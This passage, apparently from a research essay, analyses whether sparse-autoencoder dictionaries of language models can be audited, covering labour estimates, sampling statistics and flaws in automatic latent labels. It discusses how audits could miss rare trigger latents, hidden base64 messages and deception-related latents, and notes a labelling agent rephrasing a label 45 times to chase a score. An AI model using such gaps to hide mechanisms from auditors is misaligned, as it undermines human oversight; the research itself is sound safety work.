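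The three latents had different functions. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent gave much less support to digits as the next token than the letter latent did, because of how the model splits text into tokens. Two digits in a row normally become a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token is unlikely to begin with a digit.

The researchers could find no rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded its top examples, they found readable text, whereas the top examples for the other two latents contained none. The model had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data. An auditor looking for hidden messages might care about that distinction, which was invisible in the smaller dictionary.

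Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover some ideal set of fine-grained features, and that a limited dictionary summarizes them with fewer, broader latents. They also considered that some features might form continuous families, like positions along a curve, which no finite list of separate latents describes uniquely. In that case, there may be no correct number of latents at which an audit would be complete. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed feature splitting as something to understand better.

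Larger dictionaries also contain latents for new concepts. For example, the two larger Sonnet dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest one. They estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens got its own latent. At 10 hours per latent, that dictionary would take 5 million person-years.

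### Auditing a smaller dictionary

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so an auditor could choose a small one. At 10 hours per latent, 512 latents would take less than three person-years.

But broad latents hide distinctions and can be harder to interpret. In their small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found latents that were active on a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, wherever it occurred. These looked like errors, because representing such a simple pattern would be a poor use of a model's capacity. Larger dictionaries split the "P" latent into many, which were active in different contexts and had different effects on the output.

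They suggested a compromise for large models, which is to use a small dictionary to find broad categories of behaviour and then a larger one to study the details. This would work well for an auditor who already knows which categories deserve attention, but it would leave gaps in a full audit. Some latents in the larger dictionary, such as the earthquake latents, have no counterpart in the smaller one. Latents can also merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so the dictionaries don't form a simple tree, and an auditor who clears one broad latent has not necessarily cleared every narrow latent that overlaps with it.

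### Studying families together

Auditors could also keep the large dictionary but investigate related latents as a group. Suppose an auditor spends 10 hours on one member of each family and 5 minutes on each of the others, to check that the shared description fits. The San Francisco family in the largest Sonnet dictionary has eleven latents, so it would take 10 hours and 50 minutes, or about 59 minutes per latent. If all 12 million live latents came in families of eleven, the audit would take about 5,900 person-years, a tenth of the original estimate.

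Larger families would save more. With 100 latents in each, the average falls to 11 minutes per latent and the total to about 1,100 person-years. That is close to the fiftyfold saving from symmetry in the study of curve neurons. But the total can't fall below 500 person-years, however large the families are, because the 5-minute checks alone take that long. An 18-person team would need 28 years for the checks.

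These figures are probably too optimistic. Nobody has shown that most latents belong to families of this size, and 5 minutes is very little time to notice that a latent differs from its relatives. An auditor with the description "base64" and a few examples of the third base64 latent would probably have approved it, since every example would have been base64. The researchers found the difference only because they asked why the dictionary had three such latents. Grouping saves time by assuming that the members of a family are alike, so it can miss the exceptions that a safety audit is partly meant to find.

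### Hiring more people

Auditing the largest Sonnet dictionary in a year would take 60,000 researchers at 10 hours per latent, or 6,000 at 1 hour. At $200,000 per person-year, the audit would cost $12 billion or $1.2 billion. These are enormous sums for one layer of one model, but governments and large companies have paid for projects of that size.

Recruiting enough researchers would be harder than funding them. Each latent requires a researcher's judgement, and the team that produced the dictionary had only 18 members. A thousand suitable researchers would have only 10 minutes per latent if they had to finish in a year. That is about enough time to score a description from examples, as Jermyn did, but not to investigate a latent in depth. Thousands of newly trained investigators would also make mistakes and disagree, so some of the hours would have to go to checking their work.

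An audit is also most useful before a developer releases the model, or at least while people are still using it. Templeton and colleagues published their paper 11 weeks after Claude 3 Sonnet came out. Doing 60,000 person-years of work in 11 weeks would take about 280,000 people.

Describing latents might be more worthwhile if the descriptions carried over from one model to the next, and there is some evidence that they could. The typical latent in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its counterpart in their second model. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for Google's chat models by training existing ones a little further, partly because earlier work had found that most latents survive the change to a chat model. An auditor could therefore reuse many descriptions between two versions of a model, but someone would still have to confirm each match,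 since latents with a correlation of 0.72 can differ considerably. A model with a different design and training data would presumably share less.

"Impossible" is therefore too strong if it means that no amount of labour would be enough. A single team could audit the 2023 dictionary, and a large organisation could probably audit one of the Qwen Scope dictionaries. But for dictionaries with millions of live latents, the claim is true in practice, because no existing group of interpretability researchers could investigate every latent in depth while the answer was still useful. This holds at any figure from 1 to 40 hours per latent, and grouping latents into families doesn't change it for a team the size of the one Anthropic had.

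## What a random sample of latents can show

An auditor who cannot investigate every latent could investigate a few hundred, chosen at random, and draw conclusions about the rest. This works well for properties that many latents share, such as having an accurate label, but very badly for ruling out a handful of dangerous latents among millions.

### Estimating a common property

Suppose an auditor draws n latents at random and finds that a share p of them have some property. The 95% margin of error is about:

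1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The size of the dictionary does not appear in this formula and hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. If 38% of the short labels in a dictionary are wrong, a sample of 300 will usually give an estimate between 32% and 44%, whether the dictionary has 33,000 latents or 12 million.

Researchers already use samples in this way, as Jermyn did when scoring 162 latents and neurons. Templeton and colleagues read 50 random latents and 50 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. They then had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 of each and use them to predict activity on new text. On average, the predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. A hundred latents are plenty for a comparison like this. An auditor could also sample the latents that a search has rejected,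 to check whether the search is missing a lot.

### The rule of three

Ruling something out takes far more draws. Call a latent "bad" if it contributes to behaviour that the auditor wants to exclude, and suppose that n random investigations turn up no bad latents. If the true share of bad latents is p, each draw has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

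(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. After 60 operations without a death, for example, the true death rate could still be as high as 5%.

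At 10 hours each, 300 in-depth investigations take 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one researcher's time. If none of the 300 latents is bad, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dictionary's latents are. In a dictionary with 12 million live latents, nearly 120,000 could still be bad.

Few people would expect the true number to be near that limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits to make decisions can backfire, and that analysts should combine the data with what they already know. Suppose an auditor's best guess before sampling is that one latent in 100,000 is bad, which would be 120 in this dictionary, and that the auditor is fairly unsure about it. Under one standard way of modelling that uncertainty, finding 300 harmless latents lowers the expected number from 120 to 119.6. This estimate is far below 120,000,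 but almost all of it comes from the auditor's original guess.

### The chance of missing every bad latent

The same problem is easier to see with a fixed number of bad latents. Let the dictionary have N live latents, K of them bad, and let the auditor investigate n at random. Each bad latent has an n/N chance of being in the sample. If K is small compared with N, the chance that all of them escape is about:

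(1 − n/N)ᴷ

If an auditor investigates 300 latents chosen at random from a dictionary of 12 million, ten of which are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad latent is 0.025%. If all 18 members of Anthropic's 2024 team had spent a year investigating 3,600 latents between them, their chance would have been 0.3%.

To get a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) investigations:

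| Bad latents among 12 million | Investigations needed | Person-years at 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 million | 57,000 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 15,500 |
| 100 | 354,000 | 1,770 |
| 1,000 | 35,900 | 180 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 18 |
| 120,000 | 300 | 1.5 |

If only one latent is bad, the auditor has to investigate 95% of the dictionary to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling saves almost no work. An 18-person team could expect to find a bad latent within a year only if about 10,000 latents were bad.

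Finding one of the ten latents also leaves nine undetected. One may be enough to delay a release or start a search among similar latents, but a 95% chance of finding all ten would require sampling 99.5% of the dictionary.

These figures assume that an investigator always recognises a bad latent. If investigators recognise one only 80% of the time, a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad latents takes 3.9 million investigations. If there is only one bad latent, investigating every latent gives only an 80% chance of catching it. Financial auditors call this nonsampling risk. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for sampling in company audits, an auditor can check every transaction and still fail to detect a serious error.

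### Why election audits need so few ballots

Election officials get strong guarantees from small samples. They conduct risk-limiting audits by comparing randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported results. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit fails to detect a wrong outcome. The paper cites a sample of about 1,200 ballots for a Connecticut contest with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, using the most efficient method, which compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. About 1.7 million people voted in Connecticut in 2024.

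So few are enough because a wrong outcome requires many wrong records. A 1% margin in Connecticut is 17,000 votes. Changing one record from the winner to the runner-up shifts the margin by two votes (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025, *Doing More With Less*), so at least 8,500 records, or 0.5% of the total, must be wrong. By the rule of three, 600 matching ballots would rule that out. The larger figure presumably leaves room for a few mismatches.

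An audit of latents has no margin like an election's if one latent can be dangerous by itself, because harmless latents do not offset a harmful one. In an election, a single misread ballot almost never changes who won, and some errors favour the loser, so correcting them widens the winner's margin.

Election officials can also fall back on counting every ballot by hand if the sample doesn't provide strong enough evidence. For the largest Sonnet dictionary, the equivalent would be the 60,000 person-years of work that the auditor was trying to avoid.

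The comparison would be less discouraging if dangerous behaviour always involved many latents. With 1,000 bad latents, a random sample would need about 35,900 investigations, which is a lot of work but feasible for a large organisation. Feature splitting might spread a dangerous mechanism over many latents, though each might then look harmless when studied alone. Nobody knows how large K is, so an auditor can't justify a small sample by assuming it is large.

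### Sampling some latents more than others

An auditor who knows something about the latents beforehand can improve on a simple random sample by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the latents into groups and randomly drawing a chosen number from each. This helps when the groups differ and some are small. A simple random sample of 300 would include about three latents from a group that makes up 1% of the dictionary. The auditor could instead draw 100 from that group and estimate its share of bad labels to within about 10 percentage points. Weighting each group's result by its size then gives an estimate for the whole dictionary.

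Stratified sampling also helps find rare bad latents if the auditor knows where they are likely to be. Suppose nine of the ten bad latents are among the 120,000 with the largest effects on the model's output. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those nine, the auditor needs about 34,000 investigations within the group, which take 170 person-years instead of 15,500. But if none of the ten is in that group, even investigating all 120,000 will find none of them.

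In weighted sampling, each latent's chance of selection depends on a score, such as how often the latent is active. With that score, a latent active on one token in 1,000 has 1,000 times the chance of one active on one token in a million. This is a good way to estimate how often the labels an auditor sees are accurate, since auditors see common latents most often.

Weighting the sample by how often each latent activates is a poor way to find a rare trigger, such as a secret phrase that changes what the model does. A latent for that phrase would seldom activate in ordinary testing, so the weighted sample would seldom include it. A simple random sample at least gives it the same chance of selection as any other latent.

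Weighting latents by their effect on output is more relevant to safety, but a latent's activity is a bad guide to its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tried to predict how ablating a latent would change the model's answer in four language models. They used either the statistical association between the latent's activity and the answer, or the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the activation vector. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for the statistical association.

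For example, in one test Gemma 2 9B received the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 35% to 40%.

Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass through the model gives the sensitivities for a prompt. But ablating a latent has no effect on prompts where it is inactive, so a trigger latent would score zero unless the auditor's prompts happened to include the trigger. The auditor could instead estimate the effect of switching each latent on. That estimate is most accurate for small changes and depends on which output the auditor chooses to measure.

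Financial auditors can use weighted sampling with more confidence because each item's recorded value limits the damage an error in it can do. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. Their method tends to select larger transactions and can also use an AI system's guesses about which records are wrong. It corrects for the unequal chances of selection, so its guarantee holds even if the guesses are useless. The method assumes that a sale recorded at $500 can be overstated by at most $500. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can also examine every item large enough to cause a serious misstatement by itself, and sample only from the rest. Latents have no recorded value that limits their harm, so an auditor can't tell which ones could do little enough harm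 to be left to random sampling.

### A sample from a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much the choice of groups can matter. Jedryszek and Crook examined a dictionary of 2,048 latents for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins. They ranked the latents by how often they were active, divided the 20th to 60th percentile range into three bands and drew 50 latents from each. Of these 150 latents, 141 passed an initial screen.

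They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a test called intruder detection. In each trial, the model saw four stretches of protein that activated a latent and one that belonged to a different latent, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the researchers counted a latent as interpretable if accuracy reached 50%. Seventeen latents, or 12%, met that threshold.

If the 141 latents were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 18%. But this interval applies only to the bands that the researchers sampled, which leave out about 60% of the latents. If 12% of the latents in those bands are interpretable and nothing is known about the rest, the share for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 5% to 65%. The researchers chose the bands after an earlier comparison found nothing using frequently active latents, almost none of which were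 clearly interpretable. That choice made sense for finding interpretable latents, but the 12% is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

They also tried choosing latents before the intruder test by checking whether similar ones appeared in two dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Seventeen latents met their threshold, and nine of those were interpretable. Testing only these seventeen would find about half of the interpretable latents with an eighth of the testing.

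The filter rejected most of the latents that tracked specific functional sites. One of these was active on the amino acid histidine within a short pattern found in enzymes called kinases. The pattern appeared only 23 times in about 196,000 amino acids, and the latent was active on nine of those occurrences. An auditor could still find some latents like this one by using such a filter as a weight, so that low-scoring latents have a smaller chance of selection instead of none.

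The intruder tests cost $28.76 in total, or about 20 cents per latent. At that price, testing all 12 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $2.4 million, so an auditor might not need to sample for this test. But the test measures only whether a latent's examples have something recognisable in common. In this study, a simple rule based only on the highlighted amino acids did slightly better than Claude.

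### Deciding when to stop testing

Auditors also have to decide how many experiments to run on each latent, whether they sample latents or choose them another way. Ordinary statistical tests assume the researcher fixes this number in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look significant will get too many false positives.

Testing each of 32,000 latents at a 5% false positive rate would flag about 1,600 of them even if none were related to the task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the latents' activity that carry no extra information about the task. A latent counts as relevant only if it is clearly more informative about the task than its copy. By this standard, about 25% of the highly active latents in one layer were relevant.

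Khera's poster at a 2026 ICML workshop, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a method that lets researchers stop testing whenever they like. It works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the researcher starts with $1 and assumes that a latent is irrelevant, meaning that ablating it is as likely to improve the model's answer as to worsen it. Before each ablation, the researcher bets half their money, at even odds, that the answer will get worse.

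If the latent is irrelevant, the researcher has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however many ablations they run and however often they check. When a latent matters so much that every ablation makes the answer worse, the money grows by half each time and passes $20 on the eighth ablation.

Khera corrects for testing many latents by raising the dollar amount that the bets on each latent must reach. With 89 candidates and a 5% limit on the expected share of false discoveries, six latents can pass together if each reaches about $297. A single latent out of 12 million would need to reach $240 million to pass alone, but that takes only 48 winning bets in a row, so the number of bets needed per latent grows slowly with the size of the dictionary.

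Khera tried the method on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must identify which of two people received something. The method identified six of 89 candidate latents as necessary, and five of them had published interpretations that fitted the task. Knockoffs identified none on the same data.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies similar methods to estimating how well an explanation predicts the results of experiments. With these methods, a researcher can concentrate on cases where the explanation seems likely to fail, and the estimate will still be valid. In Asiaee's experiments, a version based on betting needed 10 to 30 times less testing than a simpler one. This could shorten in-depth investigations, especially the steering and ablation work.

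Betting, however, requires about as large a sample as the rule of three. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 1% of latents are bad and bets that each random draw will be harmless. If exactly 1% are bad, a fair bet pays at most $1/0.99 for each dollar staked, a gain of about 1%. Turning $1 into $20 then takes 299 harmless latents in a row, compared with 300 under the rule of three.

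## Whether short automatic labels can be trusted

A language model could label every live latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and test each label, for less than it costs to employ one researcher for a year. An auditor could then read the labels for all the live latents instead of relying on a sample. How much this helps depends on how often the labels are wrong and what the auditor wants them for.

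### Writing and scoring a label

The standard method of automatic labeling comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). For each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, the team collected texts on which the neuron was active. They showed GPT-4 some of these texts, with the neuron's activity on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern.

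To score a label, OpenAI gave it back to GPT-4 with texts on which the neuron's activity was hidden, and GPT-4 predicted the activity on each token. The score in this method, called simulation scoring, is the correlation between the predicted and true activity, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if the true activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the prediction is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction misses the weaker activation. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

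*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to SAEs and made it much cheaper. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, released a first version of the software in July 2024, and many researchers now use its successor, Delphi.

The pipeline records every latent's activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, it then picks 40 short passages where the latent is active and marks the active tokens and how strong the activity is. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reads the passages and writes the label. A latent that never activates in the 10 million tokens gets no label. This happened to 15% of the latents in one dictionary of 131,000, but to only 1% when the researchers used text closer to what the SAE was trained on.

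Paulo and colleagues mostly replaced simulation with two simpler tests for scoring labels. In detection, a model reads the label and several passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model assesses whether the marked tokens fit the label. Random guessing scores about 50% on either test.

A label can score well on one test and poorly on the other. One latent was active on the word "is" in sentences such as "this is needed because", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 90% on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fitted the description, but only 43% on detection, because the description was too vague to pick out the passages that would activate the latent.

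The table below shows Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates scaled up to the 12 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary, with 100 test passages per latent.

| Step | Using Llama 3.1 70B | Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Write the labels | $2,400 | not given |
| Detection | $71,000 | $660,000 |
| Fuzzing | $81,000 | $744,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $432,000 | $3.8 million |
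| Simulation, token by token | $2.2 million | $26 million |

Writing the labels and running both cheaper tests with Llama would cost about $154,000, while in-depth investigations would take 60,000 person-years. Most of that money would go to testing, so researchers with small budgets might be tempted to publish labels without scores.

The labels contain information about their latents. In one comparison, the median label scored 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, while randomly assigned labels scored 51% on both. Human-written labels for 100 latents scored about as well as the automatic ones.

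But a label that scores 75% can still be a poor guide to when the latent is active in ordinary text. Half of the test passages activate the latent, while in ordinary text the share is often below one in 10,000. At that rate, if a label gave the right answer for 75% of active passages and 75% of inactive ones, it would produce about 3,300 false positives for every correct prediction that the latent was active.

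### How labels go wrong

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

The choice of examples affects which of these mistakes is more likely. Paulo and colleagues used one latent's strongest examples to label it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from across the latent's full range of activity also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The label based on this wider range scored 93% on detection, compared with 74% for the narrower one.

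Another latent's strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 89%. Given random examples instead, the model wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. Random examples gave better labels on average, but an auditor can't tell in advance which latents are exceptions.

Scoring also often misses labels that are slightly too broad, because the inactive passages are usually random. Suppose a latent is active on news reports about fraud and its label is "deception". Random passages seldom contain deception, so they would rarely reveal that the label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many labels could not distinguish a latent from others with similar directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly treats a label as a hypothesis that researchers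 should test against alternatives that are hard to tell apart.

Most labels also describe only the text that activates a latent. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which could be helping to capitalize the next word or counting sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its label scored only 60% on detection.

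Another test measures how much steering a latent raises the probability a model assigns to its label after reading the resulting text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones, so some latents that look hard to interpret may just need a different kind of label.

A label can be false and still score well. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of OpenAI's labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences and checked whether the sentences activated the neuron. They also collected sentences that did activate the neuron and checked whether these fitted the label.

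On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the texts that activated them fitted the labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" and on one about Philadelphia, but not on one with "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can get high scores. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on five texts with very strong activity and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts does, and the label can get a perfect score despite being half wrong.

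They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their labels implied. For a label about years, for example, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" while setting the neuron's activation to its value on a prompt with a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. SAE latents are easier to label than neurons, so these error rates probably don't apply to them directly, but the weakness in the scoring method would affect any unit.

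A better labelling model would fix only some of these errors. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of the labeller, such as missing a shared topic or word ending, from failures of the latent. A latent may be active on passages with nothing in common, or two latents may split a concept between them for no apparent reason. Testing labels one at a time won't reveal such a split, because each latent can look clear by itself.

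### Latents that stay inactive

Even a well-chosen label can mislead an auditor if the latent has poor sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent.

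They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were active often enough to provide 15 passages in 2 million tokens and that usually stayed active when the passages were shortened.

Most of these latents had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) were active on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, which considerably overstates the result.

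Tian and colleagues also checked whether the failures were due to the latents or to unsuitable passages. Human judges compared 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so GPT-4.1-mini had mostly written suitable passages.

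One known cause of low sensitivity is "feature absorption". A latent for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific latent for algebra is active instead. Absorption seems likely to happen more in larger dictionaries, and average sensitivity did fall from 92–94% with 65,000 latents to 85–87% with a million.

These figures may be too optimistic for an audit. They leave out rare latents, and they measure sensitivity to passages like the latent's own examples, not to everything its label describes. If all the examples for a latent labelled "harmful requests" are about drugs, GPT-4.1-mini will write more passages about drugs. The latent could be active on all of them but inactive on a request for help with hacking.

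### High scores without much meaning

An auditor could use label scores to decide which latents to take seriously if labels scored well only when an SAE had found something the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each model's learned weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the result, and ran the usual labelling and fuzzing on 100 latents from each SAE.

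The labels often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially with the larger models. As a check, the researchers replaced each token's usual representation in a trained model with random noise, and the scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore be used to distinguish structure from noise, but often not to determine whether the structure comes from training.

A probable reason is that a randomised model still gives each word its own pattern of activity. An SAE can pick out these patterns, and a latent that is active on one word is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that activity in the randomised models was concentrated on fewer distinct tokens. In the trained models, it spread over more tokens in later layers, which is expected if those latents track more abstract things. They conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from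 training, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

Some of the labels in the randomised models were also plainly wrong. One latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Its label described it as active on nouns for people or things with authority over something.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scoring does detect more extreme cases. When Paulo and colleagues tested a completely untrained SAE, its labels scored only about 55%.

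The design of the test can also make it too easy. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The software had usually cut passages so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 98% right, while the language models that had read the labels got 84%. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the software had marked, but the rule still got 88% under a less favourable assumption.

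OpenAI's 2023 data had a similar weakness because the five texts with the strongest activity were listed first. On a sample of 400 neurons, simply predicting activity on the first five texts had a correlation of 0.23 with true activity, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions.

The language models used as scorers may not have relied on the middle-token rule, since they seldom made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested a commercial model on ordinary text, cut at random places to remove the clue. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activity when it had the right labels, and 0.01 with labels from other latents. The labels clearly helped, though a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

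*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that test choices, such as which text to use and which examples to draw, affected scores more than the SAE's design did and also changed which latents ranked highest. A rule such as "trust any label above 0.8" would therefore select different latents depending on the test setup. Auditors should at least compare each score with the scores of shuffled labels and simple rules on the same passages.

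### A hand check of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne's project for the SPAR research programme gives the most direct estimate of how often labels fail. They took the first 50 latents in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label them using Delphi. They compared each label with a human explanation and judged the label against five criteria. A label had to cover most of the latent's activity, be brief, remain accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

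Nineteen labels failed, or 38%. If the 50 latents are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52%. The failures were:

- Seven labels had sensitivity problems, which here means that they were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the latent seemed to be about the model's next word.
- Two were false. One latent was active on tokens ending in "u", but its label was "short substrings".
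- Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for a latent about the timing of formal events.

The last group is more inconvenient than dangerous, and excluding it lowers the failure rate to 32%. A more lenient reviewer might also have passed some of the others. But these latents came from a small dictionary for a small model, and nothing suggests that labels for a frontier model would be easier to get right.

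Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an AI agent to fix these problems. It had much the same tools as a person using Neuronpedia and could revise its label as it went. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with the ones that interpretability researchers had written by hand. These are the results for the 27 latents that all three labelled:

| Label from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best score on |
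|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 latent |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 latents |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 latents |

In the embedding test, a small model converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The project's summary overstates the gap between the humans and the other methods because it compares the humans' 58% on detection with the other methods' averages of 82% and 84%. The humans' average, calculated the same way, was 68%.

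It is still surprising that the people with the most expertise and the best tools did worst, and that the agent's extra experiments did not improve on a single reading of examples.

### Why the experts scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scorer gives careful labels lower scores. For one latent, the human label was "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and "to" in "to date", and it scored 59% on detection. Delphi's narrower label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

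The human label's score seems unjustified. Any passage containing "so far" fits both labels, and random inactive passages would seldom contain "thus far" or "to date", so a scorer that applied the labels correctly should have given them similar scores. A human labeled another latent as anticipating words related to applications. The researchers judged this label to be the correct one, but it scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

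The embedding results support this. The human labels scored within two percentage points of the others on the only test that didn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule. They apparently contained the right information, but in a form that Claude Haiku 4.5 applied poorly.

In the study by Paulo and colleagues, human labels scored as well as automatic ones, so human labels aren't at a general disadvantage. The SPAR experts were trying to meet the five criteria, so they included exceptions and effects on output. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that people don't necessarily write the labels that score best, and that labels people find good might need a different test.

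The other possibility is that many latents have no clean description. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 latents by how much of their activity fell on a single token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for latents with at least half their activity on one token, and 76.7% for latents with less than a tenth on any one token. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues also conclude in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) that SAEs do not reliably isolate one concept per latent.

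However, each of those two groups had only five latents, and a scorer that is less accurate on complicated labels would produce the same pattern. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests another explanation, that some latents look uninterpretable because most studies generate each label in one attempt, without testing and revising it.

The SPAR agent could revise its labels, but it was not a fair test of revision because it was optimizing for the same scores. On one latent, it ran five rounds of experiments and then rephrased its label 45 times to try for a 2% improvement. It seldom used steering, which did not improve its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

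The scorer probably explains most of the gap between the experts and Delphi, since the gap almost disappears on the embedding test. Messy latents may explain why all three methods did worse on some latents than others. Researchers could test this by having people predict a latent's activity from each kind of label, on passages that include near misses. If people did well with the experts' labels, the scorer would be at fault. If they also did badly, the latents would be the more likely cause.

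### What an auditor can use labels for

Labels are most useful as a search index. An auditor who wants latents related to deception can search for the word and investigate the promising results. Labels that are too broad waste some time, but the investigation will reveal the error. Labels that leave out the concept do more harm, because the auditor would never see those latents. This happens when labels are too narrow, are false or omit the latent's effect on output. Using several labels per latent, including one based on steering, would reduce the problem with little extra effort.

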